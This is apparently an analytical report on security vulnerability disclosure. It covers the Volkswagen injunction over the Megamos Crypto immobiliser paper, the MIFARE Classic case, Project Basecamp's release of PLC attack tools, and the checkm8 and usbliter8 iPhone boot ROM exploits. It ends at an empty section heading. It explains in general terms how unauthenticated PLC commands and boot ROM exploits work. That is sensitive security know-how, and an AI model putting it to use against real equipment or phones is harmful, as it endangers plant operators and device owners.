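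Birss found the software's origin "murky" and thought the claimants would probably show that it was illegitimate, according to a commentary on a motor-law blog, *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013). The seller's disclaimers showed that it knew criminals might misuse its products, and the researchers had made little effort to find out where the cipher came from. Birss did not hold the seller's Bulgarian address or the broken English on its website against it.

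Because the injunction would restrict free expression, the judge required Volkswagen and Thales to show that they would probably win at trial, a stricter test than usual. He thought they would. He then weighed academic freedom against what he called "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". Saving the company from embarrassment would not have justified the order. He also took into account that the researchers could still publish a redacted paper and get credit for their work.

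Birss harshly criticised the researchers, calling their appeal to "responsible disclosure" a self-justification for something they had already decided to do. The lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson, whose criticism Communications of the ACM reported, thought Birss had misunderstood the term. He treated it as telling the manufacturer in advance, but researchers normally also set a publication date at the start so that the manufacturer cannot delay indefinitely. The nine months' notice in this case was longer than the six months researchers often allowed for hardware. Carolina and Paterson also questioned how readily Birss had concluded that Scorpio-LK had probably misused a trade secret.

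Both criticisms are fair, but the second is stronger, because the most serious flaw could not be repaired in existing cars, however long the deadline. Volkswagen had also had less than three months' notice, which justified some delay but not an open-ended one.

The order also covered anyone who helped the authors, so the 2013 conference proceedings omitted the paper. Roel Verdult gave a talk that August about immobilisers in general that left out the paper's technical core. The dispute ended when the two sides agreed to remove one sentence, and the team presented the paper on 12 August 2015.

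### Whether the delay protected owners

Volkswagen was right that the paper would give thieves something new. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) notes that several locksmith tools already contained the cipher, but none could recover a key's secret number. Publication would have spared a criminal gang the work of extracting the cipher and finding its weaknesses. According to ITPro's *The curious case of Volkswagen's fight with the car hacking scientists*, Radboud University, where two of the authors worked, replied that the paper did not describe an easy way to steal a car and that a thief would need further information. This was true of the first attack, which required serious computing, but less reassuring about the second, which the authors had carried out on real cars in half an hour.

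Despite the injunction, a capable gang could still buy the same software, which the public judgment named, and hire someone to analyse it. Verdult and colleagues observe that once outsiders know a secret immobiliser cipher, the first published attack often follows within weeks. The court case also made it public that this cipher was worth attacking. This had the same effect as Google's announcement of its hidden quantum circuits, which drew other researchers to the problem.

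The delay could have protected owners if the carmakers had used the time well. By 2015 the researchers understood that measures were in place against the two attacks that relied on poor configuration, but nobody had fixed the cipher. They did not say when these measures began or how many existing cars had received them, so it is impossible to tell whether the extra two years helped.

Waiting for the old cars to disappear would have taken much longer. If a car lasts 15 years on average, only about an eighth of the cars would be retired in two years, according to the simple model used earlier in this report. New vulnerable cars were probably replacing some of them. Verdult and Garcia's list of Megamos Crypto cars they had experimented with includes a 2014 Seat Ibiza. Seat belongs to Volkswagen, which by 2014 had known of the flaw for at least several months.

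Owners also went without useful advice, because the instructions for blocking the 30-minute attack were in the paper that the researchers could not publish. Anyone with a suitable radio device could block the attack by locking a vulnerable transponder's memory, without knowing its secret number or PIN. Few drivers own such a device, but a dealer or locksmith could have done it for them. Volkswagen objected to publication of the cipher, but locking a key did not require it.

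Evidence on thefts does not settle the matter. The police suspicions that prompted the research concerned diagnostic devices in general and do not show that anyone had broken Megamos Crypto. No publicly documented theft appears to have used the paper's attacks, before or after 2015. But a thief with a working electronic copy of the key would leave little sign of how they made it, and crime totals do not separate this method from others. By 2011 researchers had also shown that thieves could steal keyless-entry cars by relaying the signal from a distant key, without breaking any cipher, and some gangs may have preferred that method.

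Removing the sentence probably protected car owners only a little. Verdult told Bloomberg News in 2015 that the sentence described one component of the chip's calculations, and that leaving it out made the attack much harder to recreate. But the paper still describes the cipher's structure and all three attacks, and anyone who owned the Bulgarian software could have looked for the missing component there. The removal therefore deterred casual imitators more than well-funded thieves. Readers lost very little, which makes it a better compromise than withholding the whole cipher, but it hardly justified two years of negotiation.

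One academic closely involved in the case told the Dutch magazine Computable that he could live with the change but regretted the lost time, money and effort. He added that the experience did not encourage researchers to report flaws only to a manufacturer.

### The Dutch court and the MIFARE Classic card

MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip made by NXP. In 2008 it was used in Dutch public transport, London's Oyster card and passes for government buildings. Researchers at Radboud University, led by Bart Jacobs, worked out its secret cipher and showed in March that they could break it. According to a statement from Radboud University Nijmegen (2008), they immediately told the Dutch government and NXP in confidence, and in June they sent NXP the paper they planned to present in October.

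NXP wanted more time, but Computable reported that it did not accept the university's offer to let an arbitrator set the publication date. In July, NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop publication. One of its directors said the company wanted to prevent large-scale cloning, according to DutchNews.nl's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). NXP's concern was reasonable because some customers would need years to replace their systems.

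On 18 July the court refused to ban publication. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008) summarises its reasons. A ban would restrict freedom of expression, so NXP had to show convincingly that a pressing social need required it. Publication would inform the public about a seriously defective product and help people guard against the danger. The university had acted with due care. Any damage to NXP would come from its decision to produce a defective chip, for which the researchers were not responsible.

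The last argument is sound for NXP's own losses, but it does not address harm to other people. Station operators and offices with MIFARE locks did not design the chip, and a published attack could make break-ins easier. The court's point about informing the public is more persuasive. Building managers could post guards or add another check while they waited for new cards, but only if they knew the old ones were insecure.

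Schneier's *Scientists Banned from Revealing Details of Car-Security Hack* compared the two cases in 2013 and called the Volkswagen injunction bad news for security. It treated the injunction as an attempt to protect a company's reputation, which was not the judge's stated reason. The cases also differed in ways that could have changed the result. The Radboud team had worked out the MIFARE cipher by studying cards and readers, so there was no intermediary who might have stolen it. NXP had seven months' notice of the planned publication. It also already had a newer card, MIFARE Plus, to help customers migrate, whereas most drivers could do little about a flawed cipher in their car.

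Even so, the two judges disagreed about whom publication mainly helps, and better preparation would not have resolved that. The Dutch court thought it mainly helped people protect themselves, while the English court thought it mainly helped thieves. Both rulings were preliminary, so neither gives researchers a firm rule for the next dispute.

### Preparing for a dispute

Legal threats are common enough to plan for. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports that half of the respondents in a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists had received at least one. People who had been threatened may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. Finders also have to consider criminal law. Lawfare warns that British and American anti-hacking laws often fail to distinguish clearly between attackers and researchers acting in good faith.

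A finder should contact every company whose products contain the flawed component, rather than rely on the component's maker to tell them. A locksmiths' guide from 2012 listed the cars that used Megamos Crypto, so the researchers could probably have written to the carmakers when they wrote to EM Microelectronic. Birss accepted that Volkswagen's late discovery was not the researchers' fault, but still criticised them for refusing to wait. Early notice gives a hostile company longer to prepare a lawsuit, but it also gives the finder a record of fair treatment to show the court, as the Radboud team had in 2008.

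Before starting work, the finder should record how they obtained each product and document. Analysing a chip bought openly is easier to defend than extracting its secrets from someone else's software. Paying a laboratory €50,000 may be beyond a university group's budget, but it probably costs less than two years of lawyers' time. If the software is the only affordable source, the finder should ask its seller how they learned the secret, keep the answer and get legal advice.

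Finders should discuss redactions before the conference deadline. They can ask the company to mark the exact passages it objects to and explain how each would help an attacker. An independent cryptographer could settle disagreements, similar to the arbitration Radboud had proposed over the date. Finders should also write the advice for owners as a separate document without trade secrets. If a court later blocks the paper, they will have a strong case for publishing that advice anyway.

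Researchers who agree to wait can protect their claim to the discovery with a hash commitment, as Bernstein and Lange did with their ROCA notes. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) published the SHA-512 hash of the final version of their blocked paper in a short notice with the same title, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*. SHA-512, unlike MD5, is still a sound hash function. Anyone who later receives the file can hash it, and a match proves that the paper existed by the date of the notice.

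The authors' 2013 hash cannot verify the paper they published in 2015, which lacks the disputed sentence and cites a web page they consulted in December 2014. Changing even one letter produces a different hash. To prove their priority, they would have to show someone the original file, including the sentence they had agreed to remove. A finder who expects to redact a paper should divide it into parts and publish a separate hash for each. Before hashing a short secret passage, the finder should add a long random string to it so that nobody can discover the contents by testing guesses. The finder can then publish the harmless parts and prove their date while keeping the sensitive passage secret.

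## Releasing attack tools to get equipment replaced: industrial controllers

In January 2012, a group of researchers who had been testing industrial controllers released their findings along with working attack tools. They gave the makers no notice, whereas the Megamos Crypto researchers warned the chip's maker well before they planned to publish. The group hoped that the owners of power stations and water plants would see how easily a stranger could take over their equipment, and would replace it.

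A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that runs a machine or part of a plant. It reads sensors, such as the level gauge on a water tank, and switches pumps and valves according to a program that an engineer loaded. Water treatment, power generation and manufacturing use PLCs, according to Nextgov's *Pro-Iran hackers are targeting US industrial control systems, advisory says* (2026).

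Owners in many industries keep this equipment for up to twenty years. Replacing a PLC costs more than the price of a new one. According to Control System Security's 2012 blog post *Project Basecamp*, any extensive change also needs a lot of testing, because the controllers often run a large and dangerous process.

### Attacks that use ordinary commands

Almost all PLCs of that period were insecure by design. They obeyed any properly formed network command without checking who had sent it. Peterson's *Insecure By Design* describes how the researcher Reid Wightman attacked controllers that run CODESYS, software that many makers build into their products. Wightman recorded the commands that an engineer's computer normally sends and put them into a script. The script exploited no programming error, so there was no bug to patch.

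A maker could stop such attacks by removing the commands, but engineers need them. Many PLCs have a physical key switch that can block changes to the controller's program over the network. If the switch is set to allow changes, an engineer can correct a fault at a distant pumping station without driving there, but an attacker who reaches the controller can also change the program. Similarly, a firewall that blocks every command to start a motor or raise a temperature would block legitimate commands as well as an attacker's. In Peterson's experience, most owners would not give up these functions.

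To keep the functions and block unauthorized users, a controller has to check who is sending each command. The engineer's software has to support the same check, so the owner usually needs new versions of both.

### Six researchers and seven devices

Dale Peterson founded Digital Bond, an industrial security consultancy that ran an annual conference called S4. Digital Bond's Project Basecamp had six volunteers. Peterson names four in *PLC Security*: Dillon Beresford, Jacob Kitchel, Rubén Santamarta and Wightman, who led the project. The other two stayed anonymous. The announcement gives the number of devices as six but lists seven, perhaps because one, a SCADAPack from Control Microsystems, stopped working for good early in the tests.

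The other six were the D20ME from General Electric (GE), two Allen-Bradley models from Rockwell Automation, and one device each from Schneider Electric, Koyo and Schweitzer. The team found hidden accounts, badly protected passwords and ways to change a device's program or firmware. It also found many ordinary programming errors, which the makers could have patched, so not all of Basecamp's findings were design flaws.

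Wightman presented the results at S4 on 19 January 2012. ICS-CERT's *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors* (2012) noted that the team had not coordinated with the makers or with ICS-CERT. The alert reported two new Metasploit modules for attacking the D20 and warned that less skilled people could use them to carry out attacks. The security company Tenable released plug-ins for its Nessus scanner at the same time, so owners could look for the flaws without exploiting them. More attack tools followed in February. Roberts reported for Threatpost that one of them could crash devices that use EtherNet/IP, a common industrial protocol.

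### The GE D20ME

The D20ME did worst in the tests. It sold for about $15,000, and Threatpost's *(Not) making the grade* reported that its hardware and firmware were more than two decades old. Peterson's *Project Basecamp* dates the processor to 1987 and the operating system's end of life to 1999. One of the device's main uses was in the electricity grid. GE was still selling it in 2012, although the company had admitted in a September 2010 service bulletin that it would not address the D20ME's security problems.

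GE's setup program configured the D20 over a channel that anyone on the network could use. Closing the channel would have broken GE's software, as Wightman pointed out when he later defended the project. But GE controlled both the device and the software, and could have sold replacements for both. Like D-Link with its old routers, GE was at least partly unwilling to fix the problem.

Wightman's second target was ICS-CERT, which had defined "vulnerability" at a conference in a way that left out problems a maker had designed in. Under that definition, the D20 had no vulnerability, and Wightman's tool was not an exploit and could even help an operator who had forgotten a password. Wightman suspected that makers had pressed for the definition, but called this speculation. The agency's alerts after Basecamp did call the design problems vulnerabilities, which is the clearest change anyone can credit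 to the project.

### Firesheep and the executives

Peterson modelled the release on Firesheep, a browser add-on that Eric Butler published in 2010. Firesheep let anyone in a café take over another customer's Facebook or Twitter session with a click. Researchers had described the weakness more than two years earlier, but the websites had not fixed it. After the add-on came out, so many users complained that the sites soon offered encrypted connections as an option, and within months made them the default.

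Peterson wanted the Basecamp tools to have the same effect on the people who run critical infrastructure. An engineer or a consultant could use a Metasploit module to take over a PLC in front of the company's executives. Peterson hoped the executives would then demand a secure product and pay for it. Peterson blamed GE for selling the D20ME, but also its customers for accepting it, governments for keeping quiet, and consultants, including Digital Bond, for going along with this for ten years.

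Firesheep was a poor guide to what would happen with PLCs. Its victims were the websites' users, who could see strangers hijack their accounts. A few companies could protect all these users by changing their servers. But an executive who watches a PLC fail a test has to find a better one, pay for it, and stop part of the plant to install it. Some of the public drew the wrong lesson even from Firesheep. In slides on Speaker Deck, Butler complains about headlines that blamed open Wi-Fi when the fault lay with the websites.

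Wightman made a different argument, about timing. To do serious damage, an attacker has to understand the plant as well as the controller, and in 2012 most people who might use a free tool lacked that knowledge. Wightman expected them to misuse the tools soon, though clumsily, and admitted to losing sleep over it. In five or ten years, Wightman argued, attackers would know more, and the same simple attacks would do far more harm if the controllers had not changed. An early, minor incident might scare the industry into acting before then.

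This strategy puts other people's plants at risk. It works only if the early attacks are harmless, which Wightman could not ensure, and if owners replace their equipment before later attacks.

### Objections from the industry

At the conference, Kevin Hemsley of ICS-CERT challenged Peterson for publishing before telling the makers, according to Threatpost's *More from Basecamp*. Wightman later conceded that the release was "kind of mean" and had probably cost him friends at Schweitzer, a former employer. Advance notice would have let the makers patch the ordinary bugs and prepare advice for their customers, but it would have done little about the missing sender checks, which the makers already knew about. The team could have put the bugs under a normal embargo and set a separate timetable for the missing checks, but it released everything together.

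Eric Byres of Tofino Security, which makes industrial firewalls, doubted that the tactic would work. Tofino's *S4 SCADA Security Symposium Takeaway* gives his reasons, which draw on another talk at the same conference. Sean McBride had counted 364 publicly known flaws in industrial systems since 2001, 215 of them from 2011 alone. Fewer than half had patches, and ICS-CERT had found that 60% of patches failed to fix the flaw they were written for. Byres wrote that makers had been exposed in public throughout 2011, "didn't hear their customers yelling, and went back to sleep".

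Peterson replied that Byres had misunderstood the aim, and that nobody at Digital Bond expected to shame the makers into changing. But Byres's evidence counts just as much against Peterson's actual plan, which needed customers to complain, because in 2011 they had not done so.

The customers explained why at a government-sponsored conference that spring. Control System Security reports that in a two-hour debate there, owners said they wanted obvious holes closed, such as fixed passwords. They did not want the cost, delay and extra work they expected from controllers that check every sender, and they would not refit their plants every three to five years. They thought isolating the network was enough. They also saw some value in obscurity, which public attack tools reduce, because they expected to run old equipment whatever happened. The makers said they would gladly sell more security if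 customers asked for it.

The same post answers the point about obscurity by arguing that anyone who could reach these devices could already command them, so attacking them took no effort and another free tool could not make it easier. Patrick Coyle, who writes about the security of chemical plants, disagreed in Chemical Facility Security News (2012), despite having ties to Digital Bond and generally favouring open discussion of flaws. Coyle thought that hundreds of researchers could have matched the team's work, but that the tools had still "significantly lowered the knowledge threshold" for an attack. In the harm model used earlier, this is a disagreement about k, the extra damage that publicity brings. Coyle is more convincing here, because attacking a protocol without passwords takes no effort only for someone who has already learned the protocol.

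Coyle also made the best practical case for the tools. Owners and government inspectors can use them to find out whether a plant's other defences would stop an attacker. Coyle even said that an inspection without them was not a real security inspection.

Two other specialists, Jake Brodsky and Joel Langill, thought it unfair to single out the PLC when an owner should be judging the security of the whole system. Peterson answered that Digital Bond spent most of its time advising clients on the defences around the PLCs, but still had to tell every client that an attacker who reached the PLCs would control the plant. It recommended that clients plan to replace their PLCs within one to three years.

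The argument over publishing attack code resumed in 2017, when two industrial security companies wrote demonstration malware for flaws they had found. Robert M. Lee, a co-founder of the industrial security company Dragos, disagreed with them but did not claim there was a single right answer.

### What changed in ten years

The first results disappointed Dale Peterson. According to his *2012 Articles* (2012), a post written a week after the conference included the question "Where is the outrage?" That November, Peterson (2012) wrote of the industry's "complete failure" to deal with controllers that were insecure by design. People were already demonstrating the same weaknesses in October 2003, and owners had bought many vulnerable controllers since then.

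One of those owners, a Digital Bond client since 2000, took security seriously and replaced its PLCs in 2009, but every model it could choose from was insecure by design. Executives can demand a secure controller only if a company makes one, and Wightman wrote in 2012 that some companies already did and that better products were coming.

In June 2022 the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a study named after the icefall that follows base camp on the Everest route. (OT stands for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.) The study found 56 insecure-by-design flaws in products from ten makers. Daniel dos Santos, who led the work, said in SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall* that the researchers had wanted to see how much had changed since Basecamp, and "unfortunately it's not much". Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* later raised the total to 61 flaws and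 13 makers. Of the affected product families, 74% had some form of security certification, so a buyer who chose a certified controller could still have received an insecure one.

OT:ICEFALL is good evidence that old designs survived, but weaker evidence about Basecamp's effect. Forescout looked specifically for this kind of flaw, so its count does not show what share of new controllers still had one. SecurityWeek named nine of the ten makers, and none of the nine had made a device that Basecamp tested, so the study provides little evidence about whether the companies that Basecamp embarrassed had improved.

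Ten years is also short compared with the life of this equipment. If controllers last twenty years, half or more of those in use in 2012 would still have been running in 2022, even if every new one had been secure. Slow replacement explains only part of the result, because manufacturers were still producing many of the old designs that Forescout examined.

Forescout told the makers about the flaws and obtained CVE identifiers for them, which design flaws had rarely received before. CISA responded with 17 advisories. These gave owners far more usable information than ICS-CERT's first alert about Basecamp, which offered only general advice about isolating the devices. Forescout's disclosure did not get the products redesigned either. A year later Forescout complained that makers often released incomplete patches, and that some of the security controls they tried to add were broken.

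Peterson and Byres still disagreed about how quickly the industry could solve the problem when they debated it on stage in January 2014. The Unsolicited Response Podcast (2021), which Peterson hosts, reissued the recording in April 2021 because the disagreement remained.

### Whether attackers used the tools

No public account appears to trace a major attack to a Basecamp tool, but the best-known industrial malware used the kind of weakness that Basecamp publicised. Dos Santos said that Industroyer, Triton and Incontroller all relied on missing security features in the equipment and did not need to exploit programming errors.

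The groups that later attacked industrial controllers probably did so without Basecamp's help. Industroyer, also called Crashoverride, cut power in Kyiv in December 2016 by sending ordinary commands to substation equipment. Baines notes in *Examining ICS/OT Exploits*, a 2021 paper for Dragos, that the attackers also tried to disable a protective relay using a flaw published in 2015, three years after Basecamp. Triton, found in 2017, attacked a type of safety controller that Basecamp had not tested. Incontroller, which American agencies exposed in 2022, overlaps most with Basecamp, since it could command Schneider controllers and Basecamp had tested an older Schneider model. But a group able to build Incontroller would hardly have needed Basecamp's help. Forescout's researchers took between a day and two weeks to understand a simple industrial protocol well enough to attack it, and about six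 months of one person's work for a complicated family of products. Criminals can buy the same equipment second-hand on eBay.

Smaller attacks could have gone unnoticed. Wightman said that many of the tested devices kept no record of the attacks the team had found, and Baines warns that few plants monitor their networks at the level of the controllers. Even so, there is no visible sign of the wave of amateur sabotage that critics feared and Wightman half expected. The widespread replacement of equipment that Peterson hoped for did not happen either.

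Attackers have since shown that they can disrupt plants without sophisticated malware. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory dated 7 April, describes attacks on controllers reachable from the internet, including Rockwell's Allen-Bradley line. The attackers tampered with controllers' program files and with the data on operators' screens, and some victims lost money. CPO Magazine's *Feds Warn About Iranian Hackers Expanding the List of Targeted PLCs* (2026) reported that the agencies had added more types of controller to the list of targets by 22 July. Basecamp had included two Allen-Bradley models fourteen years earlier, and ICS-CERT's first recommendation at the time was to take such devices off the internet.

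### How many industrial flaws have no patch, and how many attackers use

From March 2010 to January 2026, CISA and ICS-CERT published 3,637 industrial advisories covering 12,174 flaws, by Forescout's count. Most figures on what happened to such flaws come from companies that sell industrial security products. These companies can use a high count of unpatched flaws to sell monitoring and a low count of exploited flaws to sell advice on which to fix first.

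Dragos has published two figures for the share of 2025 advisories without a patch. A press release (Dragos, 2026) and the briefing slides in *Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (Hoffman, 2026) give 26%, while a blog post, *Launched* (Dragos, 2026), gives 25%. The 26% figure is more likely to be right, because the press release gives 25% as the share of flaws with wrong severity scores, and the blog post also differs by one percentage point from the other two documents on how many flaws needed immediate action.

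The meaning of the 26% is less clear. The press release describes advisories with "no patch or mitigation", while the slides describe advisories with no patch when they came out. The slides' wording is safer to rely on because it is the weaker claim.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2025 advisories published without a patch | Dragos |
| 4% | 2025 advisories about flaws that had public exploit code and were under attack | Hoffman |
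| 1.32% (29 of 2,203) | High or critical flaws from 2024 and 2025 with confirmed attacks | EmberOT |
| 54 flaws | Flaws with a public exploit, 2010 to early 2021, that attackers are known to have used | Baines |

The third row comes from a press release, EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026). Baines describes the 54 flaws as just under 10% of those with public exploits. That percentage seems to come from dividing 54 by the nearly 600 exploits in the collection, but there were fewer flaws than exploits because some flaws had several. If there were between 400 and 500 flaws, as the paper's "more than 400" suggests, the share is 11% to 13%.

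Either way, attackers used flaws with public exploits more often than industrial flaws in general. Researchers and attackers are drawn to the same widely used products, so the difference doesn't show that publishing an exploit multiplies the risk by ten. Also, most of the known attacks were on the computers that supervise a plant, rather than the lower-level controllers that Basecamp tested. Baines calls the figure a minimum because attacks are easiest to miss on the least monitored equipment.

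All these counts also leave out most attacks on products that are insecure by design. If an attacker sends an ordinary command to a PLC, the attack is counted only if someone has requested a CVE identifier for the missing security check. A low rate of exploitation is therefore weak evidence that such a PLC is safe.

Makers seem to have become better at patching ordinary bugs. McBride found patches for fewer than half of the flaws published up to 2011, while about three-quarters of the 2025 advisories came with a patch. The two counts are not strictly comparable, partly because coordinated advisories are often published only once a patch is ready. Shared software still causes long delays. *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported a flaw in 26 CODESYS products, with fixes available for 13.

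### Showing owners the danger without publishing the tool

Peterson's plan required somebody to take over a PLC while an executive watched, which can be done without putting the tool on the internet. A finder can demonstrate the attack on a spare controller, film it, and lend the tool to owners, consultants and inspectors who ask for it. This reaches fewer people than Metasploit does, but ten years of public tools did not produce much demand for replacements either. Scanner plug-ins like Tenable's can safely be public if they only identify the model, since attackers can already find exposed controllers with ordinary search tools.

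These tests can destroy a controller, so nobody should run them on equipment that is controlling a live process. The Basecamp team destroyed its SCADAPack early on. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, describes a similar accident at Forescout, where researchers used Claude to adapt an exploit from one WAGO controller to another and permanently disabled the second one.

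That experiment also shows that a finder now gains little time by withholding a tool when an exploit for a related model is already public. Attackers are using AI in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) covers an August advisory in which American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers. Withholding a tool still has some value, because publishing it would bring in more careless attackers, who can accidentally ruin a controller with a half-working script.

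Before any demonstration, the finder should check that a controller without the flaw is on sale, because the executive will ask what to buy. The finder should also test that controller if possible, since a certificate is not enough. If the only replacement is another model that accepts commands from any sender, as it was for Digital Bond's client in 2009, the finder should take the evidence to the makers' largest customers and ask them to require in their next contracts that controllers check who sent each command.

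## Publishing an exploit for permanent boot code: iPhones in 2019 and 2026

Project Basecamp released attack tools partly to get industrial controllers redesigned. That reason hardly applied when researchers published iPhone exploits in 2019 and 2026, because Apple's newest chips were already safe from both. The exploits attack the boot ROM, which Apple cannot change in a phone it has already sold. A researcher known as axi0mX released the first, checkm8, without coordinating with Apple. The security company Paradigm Shift worked with Apple before releasing the second, usbliter8.

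### How an iPhone checks what it runs

An iPhone starts in stages, and each stage checks that Apple has signed the next one before running it. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the boot ROM runs first and contains the key for checking iBoot, the program that loads the operating system. iBoot then checks the system's kernel. Nothing checks the boot ROM, because it is part of the chip. An attacker who takes control of it can skip the first signature check and start the phone with modified software.

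Apple can fix a flaw in iBoot or the kernel with an update, but a flaw in the boot ROM remains for as long as the chip works, even if the owner erases the phone or installs a new version of iOS.

Both exploits use Device Firmware Update (DFU) mode, a rescue mode in which the boot ROM waits for new software over a USB cable. An attacker must have the phone in hand to put it into this mode and plug it in, so neither exploit works over the internet.

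### The two releases

axi0mX found the checkm8 flaw through one of Apple's own patches. In summer 2018 Apple repaired a serious bug in iBoot's USB code, and axi0mX realised that the boot ROM had a similar problem. The Register (2019) quotes axi0mX as being sure that many other researchers had seen the patch. D-Link's late patches created the same danger for the router models it left unrepaired. Apple's A12 chip, which went on sale that September, did not have the flaw, so Apple had probably known about it for a year when checkm8 came out.

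The usbliter8 flaw is partly in a USB controller that Apple bought from the chip designer Synopsys. Malformed messages can make the controller write data to the wrong part of memory. Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) explains that the A12 and A13 boot ROMs do not restrict where the controller can write. The older A11 avoids the error in its USB software, and the A14 and later chips appear to block the stray writes.

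| | checkm8 | usbliter8 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 27 September 2019, uncoordinated | 18 June 2026, coordinated with Apple |
| Chips | A5 to A11 | A12, A13, S4 and S5 |
| iPhones | 4S to X | XS, XR, the 11 series and the second SE |
| Equipment | A cable and, for most models, an ordinary computer | A cable and a small programmable circuit board |
| After a normal restart | The attacker must run it again | The attacker must run it again |

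The S4 and S5 are Apple Watch chips, and the S5 is also in the HomePod mini speaker. The usbliter8 exploit finishes in under two seconds with the board connected, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026).

The instructions in Paradigm Shift's *usbliter8* call the exploit "tethered", meaning that an attacker has to reconnect the phone and repeat the attack after each restart. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* said instead that code installed by usbliter8 survives a restart. MacRumors may have been misled by a step in which the exploit returns the phone to DFU mode with its changes still active. CERT/CC says that restarting a phone also removes any changes made to its software with checkm8. The attacker keeps any data already copied, and can use the flaw again if they get hold of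 the phone a second time.

### What the Secure Enclave still protects

In 2013, the security company Trail of Bits used an earlier boot ROM exploit to guess passcodes and read the data on iPhones. Its *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) describes how Apple has since moved the encryption keys into the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that slows down repeated guesses. Neither checkm8 nor usbliter8 takes control of the Secure Enclave, which has its own boot ROM.

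A thief with a locked phone therefore cannot read most of its contents. Elcomsoft sells software for extracting data from phones, and its *Forensically Sound checkm8 Based Extraction of iPhone 5s, 6, 6s and SE* confirms that checkm8 cannot break the passcode. But Elcomsoft's *iOS 14.2, iOS 12.4.9, the Updated checkra1n 0.12 Jailbreak* lists data that an examiner can still copy without the passcode, including account information, the names of installed apps, message drafts, some media files and parts of the keychain, where the phone stores passwords.

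Apple could not patch checkm8, but about a year after the exploit came out it strengthened this protection in iOS 14, which limited the damage on some phones. If a phone with an A10 or A11 chip had started from DFU mode, the Secure Enclave would crash the phone rather than decrypt the owner's data. The checkra1n team, which had built a tool on checkm8, got round this on the A10 with a second flaw, called blackbird, in the Secure Enclave. iDownloadBlog later reported that nobody had a similar bypass for the A11.

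The phones that usbliter8 affects had a stronger version of this defence from the start. On the A12, the Secure Enclave's own boot ROM blocks access to passcode-protected data once the phone enters DFU mode, according to Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes*. Paradigm Shift warns that controlling the main boot ROM gives attackers more ways to target the Secure Enclave. Nobody has publicly shown such an attack on these chips, but blackbird is a reason to take the warning seriously.

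### What Apple's advance notice gave owners

Paradigm Shift thanked Apple's security team for its "prompt response, constructive engagement, and cooperation", 9to5Mac reported in *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*. Companies built software defences during the Meltdown and Spectre embargo, but Apple announced none to protect owners from usbliter8. Paganini (2026) noted in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* that a day after the release, the flaw had neither a CVE identifier nor an advisory from Apple.

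There was no official list of affected products. Paradigm Shift named the chips, but most people know that they own an iPhone 11, not that it contains an A13. Journalists had to work out the models themselves, and their lists differed. 9to5Mac included the Studio Display and one version of the Apple TV, while Paganini left out both. One reader complained in the comments on the MacRumors article that it did not list the devices, and another posted a list. Apple could have published a notice listing the models with almost no effort and without fixing the flaw.

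checkm8 owners had also waited for official information. CERT/CC published its note 83 days after the exploit. The public CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-8900* (2025), did not appear until 21 February 2025, more than five years late. CISA's assessment in that record gives the state of exploitation as "none", although its scale has a separate value for flaws with public exploit code and the code had been on GitHub since 2019.

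Advance notice could in principle have helped more in 2019, because Apple might have finished the iOS 14 defence before attackers had the code. However, Apple had apparently known enough to correct the A12 and had not yet added that defence to older phones. Apple may have added it only because the exploit became public. The timing fits, but Apple could already have been planning the change.

In 2026, Synopsys should also have been told about the controller bug, because it sells the design to many companies and Paradigm Shift thinks the bug could affect other devices. The published accounts mention coordination only with Apple. Anyone who finds a flaw in a bought-in component should also tell the component's designer and ask it to warn its other customers, who may still be able to fix products they have not yet made.

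### Who used checkm8

Hobbyists were the first to use checkm8. The checkra1n tool turned it into a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions so that owners can install any software they like. Some people consider this the main benefit, because it gives owners control of a phone they have paid for.

Security researchers wanted the same access because Apple's restrictions also stop them from examining an iPhone closely enough to find malware or new flaws. Group-IB, a security company that investigated an iPhone trojan called GoldPickaxe, recommends buying an iPhone X for this work because its boot ROM is vulnerable and it runs iOS 16. Researchers who need a newer version of iOS now have a reason to use usbliter8.

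Police examiners adopted checkra1n quickly, according to Elcomsoft, and later got tools that used checkm8 directly. These tools run from the phone's temporary memory and leave its stored files unchanged, which matters if the data will be evidence in court. Examiners who know the passcode can copy far more than an ordinary backup contains. Police forces that abuse this capability have access to it too. Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) raised this concern on the day of the release, particularly for disadvantaged minorities.

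checkm8 also worked on Apple products that people do not think of as phones, such as Apple TVs and the T2 security chip in many Macs. A researcher published details of the T2 problem in October 2020 after waiting weeks for a reply from Apple. The checkra1n team noted that Apple had left both the Apple TV and the T2 out of the iOS 14 defence.

There appear to be no public reports of criminals stealing data with either exploit. But companies have advertised tools based on checkm8 for bypassing Activation Lock, which is meant to make a stolen iPhone useless to anyone but its owner. The lack of reported data theft is weak evidence that none has occurred. Trail of Bits said nobody could detect whether an attacker had used checkm8 on a phone, and a victim who got the phone back would probably restart it before anyone examined it.

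### The arguments over releasing the code

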